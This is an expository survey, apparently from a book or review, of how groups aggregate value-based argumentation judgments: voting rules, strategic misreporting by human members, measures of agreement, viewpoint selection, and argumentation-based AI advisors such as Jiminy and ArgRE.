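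Awad and colleagues see compatible operators as mainly useful for groups such as juries, whose members share legal or moral responsibility for the outcome. They cite the philosopher David Ronnegard, who argues that one can legitimately hold every committee member morally responsible for a unanimous decision, but not necessarily for other decisions. They also cite evidence that people prefer more conservative procedures when a decision may inflict personal harm. This suggests the same person might want a cautious rule for a criminal trial and a bolder one for a planning decision.

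Mathematics cannot determine which rules people find acceptable. Awad, Bonnefon and colleagues (2017) study the question experimentally in *Experimental assessment of aggregation principles in argumentation-enabled collective intelligence*. They focus on opinion on the web, which sites already collect with likes and thumbs-up buttons, and consider such buttons insufficient for contested subjects such as politics and climate change. An experiment can show which principles people favour under the conditions it tests. It is harder to find out whether somebody in Expert 3's position would defend a majority verdict in public, or whether a city would tolerate a panel that leaves every argument undecided.

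## Can a member gain by misreporting a ranking or a verdict?

The methods so far assume that members submit what they believe. But a member who can guess her colleagues' submissions may get a better result by misreporting her own. On the diesel panel, the swap of fairness and infrastructure in Expert 2's ranking could be such a lie. She wants the ban, and under the Borda rule the swap lets it pass if ties favour the environment. The swap doesn't change her defeat graph, so colleagues who know only which attacks convince her could not detect the lie.

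### What the theorem about elections covers

A voting rule is *strategy-proof* if no voter can get a winner she prefers by submitting a false ranking. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved the best-known theorem about such misreporting, now called the *Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem*. They showed that if a strategy-proof rule always elects exactly one of three or more candidates, and every candidate can win, then the rule is a dictatorship, in which the same voter's favourite always wins.

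The theorem doesn't apply directly to value-based groups, because their members care about which arguments the group accepts, not about the collective ranking. If the values are treated as candidates and the group's top value as the winner, a lie can change the winner without changing the verdict. In the diesel debate, this is possible because every ranking that puts the environment above the economy leads to the same verdict. A lie can also change the verdict without changing the winner, as Expert 2's does when it reverses the decision on the ban but leaves the economy on top.

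If the candidates are instead the two possible verdicts on the ban, the theorem does not apply, because it requires at least three candidates. With two, majority voting is strategy-proof, because an expert who wants the ban can do no better than vote for it. An expert can gain by lying when the group asks for rankings of values and works out the verdict from them.

### Moving a value that nobody is arguing about

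Suppose three councillors are considering a proposal for a night bus, which would promote mobility. The objection that the bus would wake residents attacks the proposal and promotes quiet. A third argument, that the old bus shelters deserve protection, promotes heritage and is not involved in any attack.

Councillor 1 ranks mobility first, quiet second and heritage last. The other two rank quiet first, mobility second and heritage last. The council uses the Borda rule and breaks ties alphabetically.

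| | Mobility | Quiet | Heritage | Night bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 4 | 5 | 0 | rejected |
| Councillor 1 moves heritage up to second place | 4 | 4 | 1 | accepted |
| Councillor 2 does the same | 3 | 4 | 2 | rejected |
| Councillor 3 does too | 2 | 4 | 3 | rejected |

Councillor 1 gets the bus she wants by ranking heritage higher than she really does. This works because the Borda rule violates independence, so where she places heritage can change how mobility ranks against quiet. In a direct majority vote between mobility and quiet, she would lose two to one wherever she placed heritage.

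The others can retaliate, but if all three misreport in the same way, the council ranks heritage above mobility even though every councillor honestly puts heritage last. That ranking would matter as soon as somebody raised a heritage argument against the bus.

### When members care about one argument

Lisowski studies debates in which a single *decisive* argument, such as the diesel ban, settles what the group does. Each member submits a strict ranking, and the rule returns a collective one. A member favours the decision if the decisive argument is in the grounded extension of her own defeat graph, and opposes it otherwise. She prefers one collective ranking to another only if the first gives the decisive argument the same verdict as her own ranking and the other doesn't.

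He proves that if a member can manipulate a rule in an election for the top value, somebody can manipulate it in some debate. Suppose a member can lie to replace the group's top value *t* with a value *u* that she ranks higher. The corresponding debate has one argument for each value, and the decisive argument promotes her favourite value. The argument for *t* attacks the decisive argument, and the arguments for all the values she prefers to *t* attack the argument for *t*.

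If she is honest, *t* is on top, so nothing defeats its argument, and the group rejects the decisive argument. If she lies, *u* is on top. Its argument then defeats the argument for *t*, and the group accepts the decisive argument, as she wanted. (If *u* is her favourite value, the attack on the decisive argument simply fails.)

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to any rule that can put each of three or more values on top. Under such a rule, either one fixed member always chooses the top value, or there is a debate in which a member gains by misreporting. The proof uses a debate constructed so that misreporting helps, so it doesn't show how often misreporting would help in a debate the group already has.

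Letting one member choose the top value may not prevent manipulation. Lisowski considers a rule that does this and uses the Borda rule to order the remaining values. If the night-bus council adopted this rule and its chair put a fourth value, such as safety, first, Councillor 1 could still gain from the same misreport about heritage.

Lisowski adds that a rule with a dictator over only one value can still be fair about much of the ranking. But the top value can matter more than all the others. On the diesel panel, a member who could put the environment first would settle all seven arguments by herself.

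### Lying about attacks

Members can still gain by misreporting when a rule merges defeat graphs instead of rankings. Lisowski shows that a rule for merging graphs is open to manipulation exactly when a corresponding rule for merging rankings is. He considers only rules that always return a graph that fits a strict ranking. This excludes quota rules, but members can manipulate quota rules too.

In the stadium debate, each objection convinced only one councillor, so a majority vote on the attacks led to a stadium that nobody wanted. Councillor 1, who objects to the noise, could pretend that the cost objection also convinces her. That objection would then have two votes and defeat the stadium, as all three councillors want.

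This is consistent with a theorem by Franz Dietrich and Christian List, which Awad and colleagues mention in their study of Pareto optimality. The theorem assumes that members want the group to share their judgments on the questions it votes on. Under that assumption, a judgment aggregation rule is strategy-proof exactly when it is independent and monotonic, and the majority rule for attacks is both. The assumption fails for Councillor 1, who doesn't mind if the group misjudges an attack as long as it rejects the stadium.

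### Making lies difficult or pointless

If no acceptable rule is strategy-proof, a group might choose one that is hard to manipulate. Lisowski proves that if finding a successful lie under some rule is NP-hard in elections, it is also NP-hard in debates. This applies to the single transferable vote, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places. A similar result holds for merging graphs.

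He concludes that this can eliminate manipulation in practice, which seems too optimistic. NP-hardness describes how difficult a problem can become as it grows, and many debates involve only a few values. An expert on the diesel panel who knows her colleagues' rankings can try all 24 rankings she could submit. Ten values allow about 3.6 million rankings, which is still not many for a computer. Uncertainty about what the others will submit is probably better protection against manipulation.

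Lying is also pointless if every possible audience reaches the same verdict on the decisive argument. Lisowski calls an argument *guarded* if a chain of attacks among arguments with the same value ensures that everyone rejects it. In the simplest case, the argument is attacked by another that shares its value and is itself unattacked. For example, if somebody objects that scrapping working diesel cars does more environmental harm than it prevents, and nobody has a reply, no ranking could lead an audience to accept the ban.

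His formal definition and example both get the length of the chain wrong. In the example, one argument attacks the ban and another defends the ban by attacking that argument, which makes a chain of three. The result holds only if the chain has an even number of arguments, counting the ban as the first, and the arguments in even places have no attackers outside the chain. Even with this correction, the safeguard works only when the members have nothing to disagree about.

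The model also assumes that a member wants whatever her own ranking supports, so it leaves out ulterior motives. Lisowski gives an example with a single decision-maker, a mayor who owns an electric car factory. She doesn't care about any of the values, but she can justify the ban by claiming to rank the environment above the economy. A more cautious mayor might look for a ranking close to her real one, so that people would believe her. Deciding whether a suitable ranking exists within a given distance of her real one is NP-complete. Lisowski leaves to future research the case of groups whose members have such motives.

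### Lying about the verdict

Members who submit labellings can also lie. Awad and colleagues again assume that a member prefers verdicts close to her own. If she measures closeness by counting disagreements and treats undecided as halfway between in and out, a disagreement between in and out counts twice as much as one between undecided and either of them.

A member may instead refuse to trade one disagreement for another. If undecided counts as halfway between accepted and rejected, she then prefers one verdict to another only if it adds no outright contradictions and no milder disagreements.

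A lie is *benevolent* if it benefits at least one other member and harms none, and *malicious* if it harms somebody. The table summarises the results for the three operators that never contradict a submitted labelling.

| How members compare verdicts | Sceptical operator | Credulous and super-credulous operators |
|---|---|---|
| They count disagreements | lies can pay, but all are benevolent | lies can pay and may be malicious |
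| They refuse to trade, and undecided is as bad as wrong | lies can pay, but all are benevolent | lies can pay and may be malicious |
| They refuse to trade, and undecided is halfway | strategy-proof | lies can pay and may be malicious |

The two detectives who want to charge the suspect for different reasons show how a benevolent lie works. Detective 1 trusts only the witness and Detective 2 only the fingerprints, so the sceptical operator leaves all six arguments undecided. If Detective 1 pretends to trust the fingerprints as well, the team accepts them, rejects the suspect's innocence and charges him. The verdict then differs from Detective 1's real opinion on four arguments and from Detective 2's on two, down from six for each.

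If a contradiction counts twice as much as an undecided argument, Detective 1 gains nothing by lying, because the verdict contradicts her on two arguments and leaves two others undecided, which again totals six. She would gain by lying if the two detectives shared one more conclusion.

Under the sceptical operator, a member cannot gain by misreporting if she treats undecided as halfway between accepted and rejected and would not accept a worse result on one argument for any number of better results on others. If she reports honestly, the verdict never contradicts her and decides nothing she left open. Any verdict she preferred would have to do the same, so every member would agree with everything in it. But the operator already returns the most committed admissible verdict of that kind.

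This protection disappears if Detective 1 cares only about charging the suspect, as a member would in Lisowski's model, because her lie gets the suspect charged.

Under the credulous operator, a member's lie can harm a colleague. Suppose one detective believes the witness and another is undecided, so the team accepts the statement because nobody objects. If the undecided detective would rather leave the matter open, she can pretend to disbelieve the witness. The conflict makes the team's verdict undecided, which is better for her and worse for her colleague, however they measure closeness to their own verdicts. Audiences with strict rankings are never honestly undecided, so this lie does not arise among them.

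Awad and colleagues see the benevolence of lies as an advantage of the sceptical operator, but they consider only members when they assess who benefits. The prosecutor goes to court believing that both detectives trust the fingerprints, and Detective 1 has to defend evidence she considers worthless, even though the operator was supposed to spare her that.

### Changing who counts and what they value

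Members can also influence a debate before anybody votes, by choosing which arguments to reveal. Awad and colleagues compare the people in their model to jurors, who all receive the same information, and contrast them with litigators, who make that choice. Iyad Rahwan, Kate Larson and others have studied the litigators' case, in which a participant may gain by withholding an argument.

Baum (2024) gives an even broader account in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, which concerns AI systems designed to follow the combined values of a society. Baum defines manipulation as any action that changes those combined values to suit the person who takes it. This includes false voting, but also changing whose values count, how the system measures them, or how it combines them.

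| | While designing the procedure | Once it is in use |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts | counting only one's allies | killing rivals or keeping them from voting |
| How to measure their values | asking loaded questions | propaganda, forced assimilation, false voting |
| How to combine the values | gerrymandering | (Baum treats changes here, including hacking, as changes to the design) |

On the diesel panel, a mayor who wants the ban could appoint two more experts who sincerely share Expert 2's ranking. The environment would then beat fairness by eight Borda points to seven, and the ban would pass. She could also persuade Expert 1 to swap her two lowest values, fairness and the environment. That would also pass the ban, although Expert 1 would still reject it because of the missing charging stations. A strategy-proof rule would not prevent either tactic, because no expert misreports her views.

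Past violence can have the same effect. Baum argues that the genocide of Indigenous peoples left their values underrepresented today, including the greater intrinsic value they tend to place on nonhumans and future generations. A system that counts the values of everyone alive today would reproduce that bias even if its designers did not intend to favour anyone.

Baum's definition of manipulation also covers teaching ethics and campaigning for women's suffrage, so not every such influence is bad. A group needs a standard for telling good influence from bad, and it cannot derive this standard from its combined values, because those depend on whose values are counted and how.

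Baum suggests asking whether the existing collective procedure permits an action, whether the action improves the procedure, and whether it is right on independent ethical grounds. The independent grounds are essential because, if only living people count, killing opponents doesn't make the count less accurate, and under a dictatorship there may be no collectively chosen law against it.

The remedies depend on the kind of influence:

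- To stop organisers from picking convenient members, a group can adopt a principle about who counts, for instance that everyone affected by a decision has a say. For the diesel ban, that would include the artisans.
- Against gerrymandering, it can require that the method of combining values not systematically favour any side.
- Education and open public debate can counter propaganda, while coercion calls for law enforcement.
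- Technical safeguards can protect an AI system against misleading inputs designed to confuse it.

An AI system could also follow people's combined values only where doing so does not seriously reduce overall wellbeing, which would limit the damage from manipulated values. But someone still has to choose the measure of wellbeing, and Baum warns that designers can manipulate any ethical framework, including those that don't depend on what people value.

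## Does the group need a single verdict at all?

Members have a reason to manipulate a verdict because it commits the whole group. A group that only advises, or that doesn't have to act yet, can report its disagreement instead of a verdict. *Collective Acceptability in Abstract Argumentation* (Baumeister, Neugebauer and Rothe, 2021) surveys ways to determine which arguments are acceptable to a group, and relates the question to computational social choice. Some of the options don't give a full verdict, so anyone who wants to act on them has to add something, such as a default or a threshold.

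### What everyone accepts and what someone accepts

The simplest report consists of two lists, one of the arguments that every member accepts and one of those that at least one member accepts. In the stadium debate the lists are identical, because all three councillors accept the three objections and nobody accepts the stadium, so the council needs nothing beyond the lists. On the diesel panel, where Experts 1 and 3 disagree about every argument, the first list is empty and the second contains all seven.

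As a group grows, the first list can only shrink and the second can only grow. The diesel ban is acceptable under 18 of the 24 possible rankings, but if experts drew their rankings at random, three experts would all accept the ban only 42% of the time, and ten would all accept it only 6% of the time.

Objectively acceptable arguments stay on the first list whoever joins the group, because every possible audience accepts them. They can still have attackers. Suppose *a* attacks *b*, *b* attacks *c* and *c* attacks *a*, where *a* promotes health and the other two promote the economy. If health ranks higher, *c*'s attack on *a* fails, so *a* is accepted. If the economy ranks higher, *a*'s attack on *b* fails, so *b* defeats *c* and *a* is again accepted. Bench-Capon shows that in any such ring of three arguments and two values, every audience accepts the argument whose value differs from the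 others'. He calls an argument *indefensible* if no ranking of the values makes it acceptable, and a group can drop such an argument without consulting its members.

The members' values may still be reconcilable when the first list is empty. An offer from the national government to cover the extra costs of the diesel ban would defeat F (there is no money). All three experts would then accept the ban, both remedies and G (health matters more) without changing their rankings.

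A decision-maker who acts on the first list needs a default for everything that isn't on it. If the default is to change nothing, diesel cars stay on the road even though two of the original panel's three experts want the ban. The decision-maker may also have to supply reasons for the conclusions on the list, because the list, unlike the sceptical operator, includes conclusions that members reach for incompatible reasons. The second list shows which arguments have an advocate, but nobody could act on all of it, since it contains both F and G.

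### How far do the members agree?

The two lists treat a group that almost agrees on an argument the same as one that is evenly split. *Disagree and Commit* (Kampik and Nieves, 2025) measures degrees of agreement. The title is a management slogan meaning that people should argue first and then carry out a decision together, even if some still have doubts.

The group first chooses a *topic* T, the set of arguments it wants to agree on. If a member accepts the set E and the group considers the option S, their similarity is the share of topic arguments that both accept or both leave out:

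*h*(E, S) = ( |T ∩ E ∩ S| + |T ∖ (E ∪ S)| ) / |T|

A member's *satisfaction* with S, written satᵢ(S), is the highest similarity between S and any of her extensions. There are three degrees of agreement for a group of *n* members:

- *minimal agreement* = max over S ⊆ T of minᵢ satᵢ(S)
- *mean agreement* = max over S ⊆ T of (1/*n*) Σᵢ satᵢ(S)
- *median agreement* = max over S ⊆ T of medianᵢ satᵢ(S)

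In their value-based example, *a* and *b* attack each other, *c* attacks *b*, and *d* attacks *c*. Each argument promotes a different value. Each member compares only two of the values, and an attack succeeds for her if she doesn't compare the values of the two arguments involved.

| | Preference | Accepted | Similarity to {*a*, *d*} |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | *a*'s value over *b*'s | *a*, *d* | 1 |
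| Member 2 | *b*'s value over *a*'s | *b*, *d* | 1/2 |
| Member 3 | *c*'s value over *d*'s | *a*, *c*, *d* | 3/4 |

With the option {*a*, *d*}, the lowest satisfaction is 1/2, and the mean and median are both 3/4. No other option does better on any of the three measures, so these values are the group's degrees of agreement.

The next table applies the measure to several options for the original diesel panel, with all seven arguments as the topic.

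| Option | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Lowest | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, D, F | 1 | 6/7 | 0 | 0 | 13/21 | 6/7 |
| A, B, D, F | 6/7 | 1 | 1/7 | 1/7 | 2/3 | 6/7 |
| A, C, D, F | 4/7 | 5/7 | 3/7 | 3/7 | 4/7 | 4/7 |
| nothing | 4/7 | 3/7 | 3/7 | 3/7 | 10/21 | 3/7 |
| all seven | 3/7 | 4/7 | 4/7 | 3/7 | 11/21 | 4/7 |

The panel's minimal, mean and median agreement are 3/7, 2/3 and 6/7. The definition allows any subset of the topic as an option, coherent or not, so 55 of the 128 possible sets reach the minimal degree, including the set that accepts nothing and the set that accepts everything. If the panel considers only verdicts that some ranking produces, the three degrees stay the same, but only two options reach 3/7: {A, C, D, F}, the ban with a subsidy for artisans, and {A, B, E, F}, the ban with new charging stations. A mediator might well start with those two.

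For three people, minimal agreement is always at least one half, or just below it if the topic has an odd number of arguments. For seven arguments the bound is 3/7, so the panel is as divided as three people can be. Kampik and Nieves claim that the bound holds for groups of any size, but larger groups can fall below it. Suppose the topic has two arguments and the group has four members. One accepts both arguments, one accepts neither, and the other two each accept a different one. Whatever the group chooses, one member holds exactly the opposite view, so minimal agreement is zero.

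The degrees of agreement also depend on the topic. If the topic contains only the ban, the panel's minimal agreement falls to 0 and its median agreement rises to 1. Experts 2 and 3 then seem to agree perfectly, although they support quite different policies.

### Which value causes the disagreement?

Kampik and Nieves define the *impact* of a value as the current degree of agreement minus the degree after deleting every preference that involves the value. A negative impact means those preferences reduce agreement. In their example, the value of *b* has an impact of −1/4 on both minimal and median agreement, and −1/6 on mean agreement.

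On the diesel panel, the same calculation gives:

| Value | Minimal | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | −4/7 | −1/3 | −1/7 |
| Environment | −4/7 | −1/3 | −1/7 |
| Fairness | 0 | 0 | −1/7 |
| Infrastructure | 0 | 0 | −1/7 |

This points to the conflict between the economy and the environment, where Expert 3 disagrees with the other two. But the measure exaggerates how easily the panel could resolve it, because it counts a member who can't decide as satisfied with either answer. Without preferences about the economy, F and G are deadlocked for everybody, and each expert has two preferred extensions. All three share {A, C, E, G}, so the measure shows complete agreement, even though Experts 1 and 3 could just as well accept {B, D, F}, which rejects the ban.

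### Will the agreement last?

A group that commits to a partial agreement needs some confidence that the agreement will survive new arguments. Kampik and Nieves prove that complete agreement, where every member accepts all the topic arguments, survives if the topic doesn't change and no new argument defeats anything in the set that a member accepts. Under the preferred semantics, for example, each member's set still defends itself, so she can keep all of it, and all three degrees stay at 1.

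If the members jointly accept only part of the topic, that part is equally safe. The exact limit on how far minimal agreement can fall relies on the faulty claim about one half, but a weaker guarantee holds for groups of any size. If everybody accepts three of five topic arguments and the same conditions hold, minimal agreement can't fall below 3/5. Adding new arguments to the topic weakens the guarantee, because those three then make up a smaller share of the topic.

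None of this helps when a new argument defeats one that members accept, as the government's offer defeats F for Experts 1 and 2. Agreement rose to 1 in that case, but another argument could have reduced it.

Members can also promise to keep their earlier conclusions unless an acceptable and well-defended argument attacks them. In one example, three members begin by accepting the same three arguments. Somebody then adds two arguments that attack themselves and some of the original three. Because the members use different semantics, their minimal agreement drops from 1 to 1/3. The promise would keep it at 1, but two members would then defend conclusions that their own semantics no longer support.

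Kampik and Nieves generated random value-based frameworks with three members and a separate value for each argument to see what happens without such conditions. They started with one to ten arguments, added between one and fifteen more, and repeated this 30 times for each number of additions. Median agreement changed least and minimal agreement most, and the changes were larger when new arguments could join the topic. Adding more arguments did not clearly cause larger changes in minimal or mean agreement.

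In a second experiment, with 5 to 20 arguments, Kampik and Nieves measured the impact of one randomly chosen value. It was typically no more than 10% of the largest possible impact, and the averages never exceeded 20%. On the diesel panel, the economy has the largest impact that three members and seven arguments allow. Random frameworks may therefore be a poor guide to debates that depend on a single conflict, and Kampik and Nieves call for tests on real data.

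A decision-maker still has to decide which degree to use and how much agreement is enough. A median of 6/7 might satisfy a company that needs most of its managers to agree, but it would not reassure Expert 3, whose satisfaction could be zero. The decision-maker also has to choose an option, since several may reach the same degree.

### A few viewpoints instead of one

A large online discussion may contain several coherent positions, and a list of the most popular comments can mix them up. In *Combining Voting and Abstract Argumentation to Understand Online Discussions*, Michael Bernreiter, Jan Maly and their colleagues propose to report a small number of positions that together represent the participants. Each voter approves any arguments she likes, and each reported viewpoint is a preferred extension of the shared framework. If A(*i*) is the set that voter *i* approves, a viewpoint π represents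 her to the degree

rep*ᵢ*(π) = |π ∩ A(*i*)| / |A(*i*)|

When there are several viewpoints, a voter's score depends only on the one that represents her best. A voter who approves conflicting arguments may never reach a score of 1, so an alternative score divides by the largest number of her approved arguments that any single viewpoint contains. With this alternative score, one viewpoint per voter is always enough to represent everybody perfectly.

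If the report has room for only *k* viewpoints, the organisers need a rule for choosing them. The *utilitarian* rule maximises the average score, and the *egalitarian* rule maximises the lowest. The *harmonic* rule is a compromise that gives the worst-represented voter a weight of 1, the next 1/2, then 1/3, and so on. A fourth rule, *MaxCov*, maximises the number of voters with a score of 1.

Bernreiter and colleagues tried these rules on eight comments from a Canadian discussion of electoral reform. The comments support first-past-the-post, proportional representation or two more specific systems, and together they have eight preferred extensions. When two viewpoints must be chosen, the utilitarian rule and MaxCov select two that favour proportional representation, though one also includes the claim that first-past-the-post brings stable government. The average score is 0.938, but voters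 who approved only the complaint that proportional representation leads to gridlock score 0. The egalitarian and harmonic rules replace the second viewpoint with one that supports first-past-the-post. The average then drops by less than 0.002, and no voter scores below 0.5.

MaxCov has the different advantage of guaranteeing *justified representation*. Suppose a rule selects *k* viewpoints for *n* voters. Whenever a single viewpoint could fully represent a group of at least *n*/*k* voters, justified representation requires the selection to fully represent at least one of them. If MaxCov left out a whole group, its *k* viewpoints would fully represent at most *n* − *n*/*k* voters. At least one viewpoint would then add fewer than *n*/*k* voters, and replacing it with the group's own viewpoint would increase the total. That is impossible, because MaxCov already maximises the total. The other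 three rules don't guarantee justified representation. Fully representing every member of every such group is sometimes impossible, since one voter can belong to several groups with different viewpoints.

The researchers also ran simulations in which 100 voters cast ballots based on five viewpoints, with varying levels of noise. Results were only slightly worse when three or four viewpoints were selected instead of five, and only slightly better with more than five. The utilitarian rule did best on most measures, while MaxCov served the worst-represented voters poorly. Exact calculation soon became too slow, finishing only one of 30 cases within 45 seconds when there were 23 to 27 preferred extensions. A version that picks one viewpoint at a time finished all 30, in 0.06 seconds on average. The utilitarian score of selections made this way averaged at least 99% of the best possible at every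 noise level.

On the diesel panel, the shared framework has two preferred extensions, {A, C, E, G} and {B, D, F}. Reporting both extensions represents Experts 3 and 1 fully. Expert 2 gets a score of 3/4 because no preferred extension contains both the ban and B, the artisans' objection to it.

If viewpoints that come from rankings were also allowed, the panel could report {A, C, E, G} and {A, B, D, F}, and all three experts would score 1. Expert 1 would count as fully represented even though both viewpoints accept the ban, which she rejects, because the score counts only what she approves. Bernreiter and colleagues suggest adding disapprovals in future work, and a value-based group would need them.

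Somebody also has to turn the discussion into a framework first. For the Canadian example, the researchers added the attacks by hand. They warn that a moderator's bias could affect this step, and that software for extracting attacks from text still has problems. Once the viewpoints have been identified, a decision-maker has to choose one or work out a compromise. She could put them to a second vote, which would have the advantage that every option is coherent.

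### Scores instead of verdicts

Votes can also produce a score for each argument. *Collective argumentation* treats such measures of group support as a separate line of research. In the *social* frameworks that João Leite and João Martins introduced in 2011, people vote for or against arguments, and an argument's strength depends on the votes for it and the support for its attackers.

A simple rule of this kind takes the share of votes in favour of an argument and multiplies it, for each attacker, by one minus the attacker's strength:

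strength(*a*) = support(*a*) × Π (1 − strength(*b*)), over all attackers *b* of *a*

If each diesel expert votes for the arguments she accepts and against the rest, F has a support of 2/3 and G of 1/3. They attack each other, so one has to calculate their strengths together, which gives 4/7 for F and 1/7 for G. The strengths of the other arguments follow from these.

| Argument | Support | Strength |
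|---|---|---|
| B, D, F | 2/3 | 0.57 |
| C, E, G | 1/3 | 0.14 |
| A (the ban) | 2/3 | 0.12 |

The ban has as many votes as any other argument but ends up weakest because two strong objections attack it. This is unfair to Expert 2, who had already considered both objections when she voted for the ban and had decided that the environment matters more. The formula counts them against the ban a second time. The problem would disappear if people voted only on how convincing an argument is in itself, but we can hardly expect voters on a website to ignore every objection they have read.

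A discussion site can publish such scores as they are, but a city deciding whether to ban diesel cars needs a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, it accepts B, D and F and rejects the ban, as it would after merging the defeat graphs. With a threshold of 0.1, it accepts all seven arguments, including the conflicting claims that there is no money and that the city should spend whatever it takes.

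## What can an AI system that acts for a group take from these methods?

An AI system that only informs a group can report the group's disagreements, but one that acts for the group has to choose an action, often with nobody available to ask. A smart speaker, for example, serves the people who live with it, but its manufacturer cares about liability and reputation. The residents and the manufacturer may want the device to do different things, and the law constrains both.

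In *The Jiminy Advisor*, Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023) propose a software component that settles such conflicts by argumentation. They don't want to decide moral questions by majority vote or to give the same party priority in every situation.

### A smart speaker detects a threat

In their main example, a smart speaker whose manufacturer is registered in Norway has recorded something that suggests a danger to many lives. Each stakeholder has already supplied *norms*, which are if–then rules.

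| Stakeholder | Norm |
|---|---|
| Law | A device from this manufacturer should comply with the law. |
| Law | A company doing business in Norway should comply with the GDPR, the European data protection regulation. |
| User | A device that collects data should protect its users' privacy. |
| User | A device that learns of a grave danger to society should report it. |
| Manufacturer | A device that detects such a danger should collect data without asking permission. |
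| Manufacturer | A company registered in Norway counts as doing business there. |

When a norm's condition holds, the norm produces an argument. All the stakeholders share a list of conflicting conclusions, which determines which arguments attack which. For instance, the arguments for protecting privacy and for complying with the law attack each other. The argument for protecting privacy also attacks the argument for reporting the danger, but not the reverse.

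Jiminy first considers each stakeholder separately. The law requires compliance, and the manufacturer wants to collect data. The user's norms of privacy and reporting conflict, and she accepts only privacy because it defeats reporting. No two stakeholders agree, so Jiminy tries three remedies in turn.

It begins by putting all the arguments into one framework. This produces two preferred extensions, one in which the speaker collects data and reports the danger, and one in which it protects privacy. Reporting is an option again because the manufacturer's argument defeats the argument for privacy. Neither extension includes complying with the law any longer.

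Next, Jiminy pools the norms, so that one stakeholder's norm can satisfy the condition of another's. The manufacturer's norm establishes that the company does business in Norway, and the law's norm then requires it to comply with the GDPR. This argument, which neither stakeholder could have built alone, attacks collecting data without permission and so defends complying with the law, but there are now three preferred extensions instead of two.

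As a last resort, Jiminy applies rules about whose view takes precedence. In the example, the law outranks the manufacturer whenever a device collects data. The law also outranks the user if the device has found a danger, and the user outranks the law if it hasn't.

| Step | Possible recommendations |
|---|---|
| Each stakeholder alone | comply with the law; protect privacy; collect data |
| All arguments together | collect data and report; protect privacy |
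| All norms together | comply with the law and the GDPR and report; collect data and report; protect privacy and comply with the GDPR |
| Precedence rules | comply with the law and the GDPR and report |

The law now outranks both other stakeholders. Its argument for compliance defeats privacy, which was the only argument attacking reporting, so the speaker reports the danger. If it had found no danger, the same definitions would lead it to protect privacy and comply with the GDPR.

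Pooling the norms sometimes yields a single outcome without precedence rules. In a variation, the law has no GDPR norm and instead permits companies doing business in Norway not to protect privacy. Permissions describe exceptions, so they take priority over obligations. Only one extension remains, in which the speaker complies with the law and reports the danger.

The precedence rules work much like a ranking of values, with stakeholders in place of values. But a value ranking can only cancel attacks, while a precedence rule can also reverse them. For example, the manufacturer's argument defeats compliance with the law before the rules apply, but is defeated by it afterwards. The rules also give up anonymity, because the outcome can depend on who submitted a norm. For sensitive applications, Liao and colleagues suggest that stakeholders could agree to stop at the earliest step without a conflict,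 so that nobody takes precedence unless necessary.

The outcome depends heavily on which conflicts are listed. It is odd, for example, that complying with the law rules out protecting privacy when complying with the GDPR does not. If we delete only the conflict between the law and privacy, the precedence rules lead the speaker to comply with the law and the GDPR, protect privacy, and not report the danger.

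### How far has anyone built this?

The 2023 article contains definitions, proofs and worked examples, but no implementation or experiment. Jiminy can handle only situations that the stakeholders foresaw when they wrote their norms. It may also be too slow, since the number of candidate extensions grows exponentially from one step to the next. For self-driving cars, Liao and colleagues suggest working through the steps in order and using the latest result when time runs out.

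An earlier version, *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2019), is closer to value-based argumentation. It describes a smart home that detects marijuana in a teenager's room and has to decide whether to alert the police. The example has two preferred extensions. In one, the home calls the police for the sake of legality and health. In the other, it leaves the matter to the parents for the sake of health, responsibility, autonomy, privacy and being good to customers.

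The house chooses between these extensions with a ranking that puts legality first and health last. It also needs a rule for comparing sets of values. Under what the paper calls the democratic principle, one set is at least as good as a second if, for each value in the second, the first contains a value that ranks at least as high. The police call then wins because only its set contains legality. Under the elitist principle, the first set is at least as good if each of its values ranks at least as high as some value in the second. This produces a tie, because both sets contain health and every value ranks at least as high as health.

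The paper takes the ranking of values as given. A group whose members rank the values differently would first have to merge their rankings, and would face the difficulties that Arrow's theorem implies.

### Language models as negotiators

Writing norms by hand is slow, and language models might be able to supply the arguments instead. *ArgRE* (Cheng, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to negotiate requirements for new software. Five agents each argue for one concern: safety, efficiency, sustainability, trustworthiness or responsibility. The agents represent qualities of the software, and nobody asked a group of people to rank those qualities.

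One example concerns the perception system of a self-driving car. The safety agent proposes allowing 500 milliseconds to check the sensor data. The efficiency agent objects that the car needs an answer within 30 milliseconds. The safety agent then proposes a fast check within 30 milliseconds and a thorough one within 500.

ArgRE turns this exchange into an argumentation framework. A critique attacks the proposal it criticises, and a refinement attacks both the original proposal and the critique it resolves. The final refinement has no attackers, so it belongs to the grounded extension and becomes a requirement. The framework also records which objection led to the change.

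Cheng and colleagues tested the system on five case studies, with 30 runs in all. Independent evaluators gave its justifications an average score of 4.32, compared with 3.07 for a version that merges requirements without argumentation. The requirements covered 84.7% of the compliance criteria, while the baselines covered less than 48%. The system preserved 94.9% of the intended meaning, as measured automatically by text similarity, which is about the same as without argumentation. It averaged only 40.9% on a measure of how completely its decisions can be traced.

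These results suggest that argumentation can make a negotiation easier to follow, but they are weaker evidence that it improves the decision. Within a negotiation between two agents, the attacks never form a cycle, and an unanswered refinement always survives. The important judgement, whether the refinement really resolves the critique, comes from the negotiation and the model that reads it. If the model gets this wrong, the framework still accepts the refinement.

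The figures also don't measure how reliably a language model can detect conflicts between separate negotiations. ArgRE uses a model to look for such conflicts, but in the main experiment it kept only those reported with a confidence of at least 0.85. None reached that level, so every attack came from the fixed rules about critiques and refinements. With a lower threshold, the model adds attacks, cycles appear, and the grounded and preferred extensions differ. ArgRE can then keep the arguments that all the preferred extensions share, or choose the extension with the highest total weight, using priorities someone has set for the project.

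Neither Jiminy nor ArgRE is a deployed system that merges several people's rankings of values and acts on the result. The case for using such methods in AI rests on theory, worked examples, and experiments with related systems.

### The designer's choices

Someone has to make at least six choices before any aggregation rule can run. The theory helps much more with some of these choices than with others.

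- *Who counts?* The smart speaker has one user with one set of norms, although a household may contain several people who disagree. Guests whose voices it records have no say, and neither do the people in danger. Aggregation theory starts from a list of members and can't supply it.
- *Which arguments, conflicts and value labels does the system use?* Deleting one conflict silenced the speaker, and relabelling one argument as a plain fact reversed the diesel panel's majority. The theory can show that some reported attacks don't fit any value rankings. It can't establish whether protecting privacy really conflicts with obeying the law.
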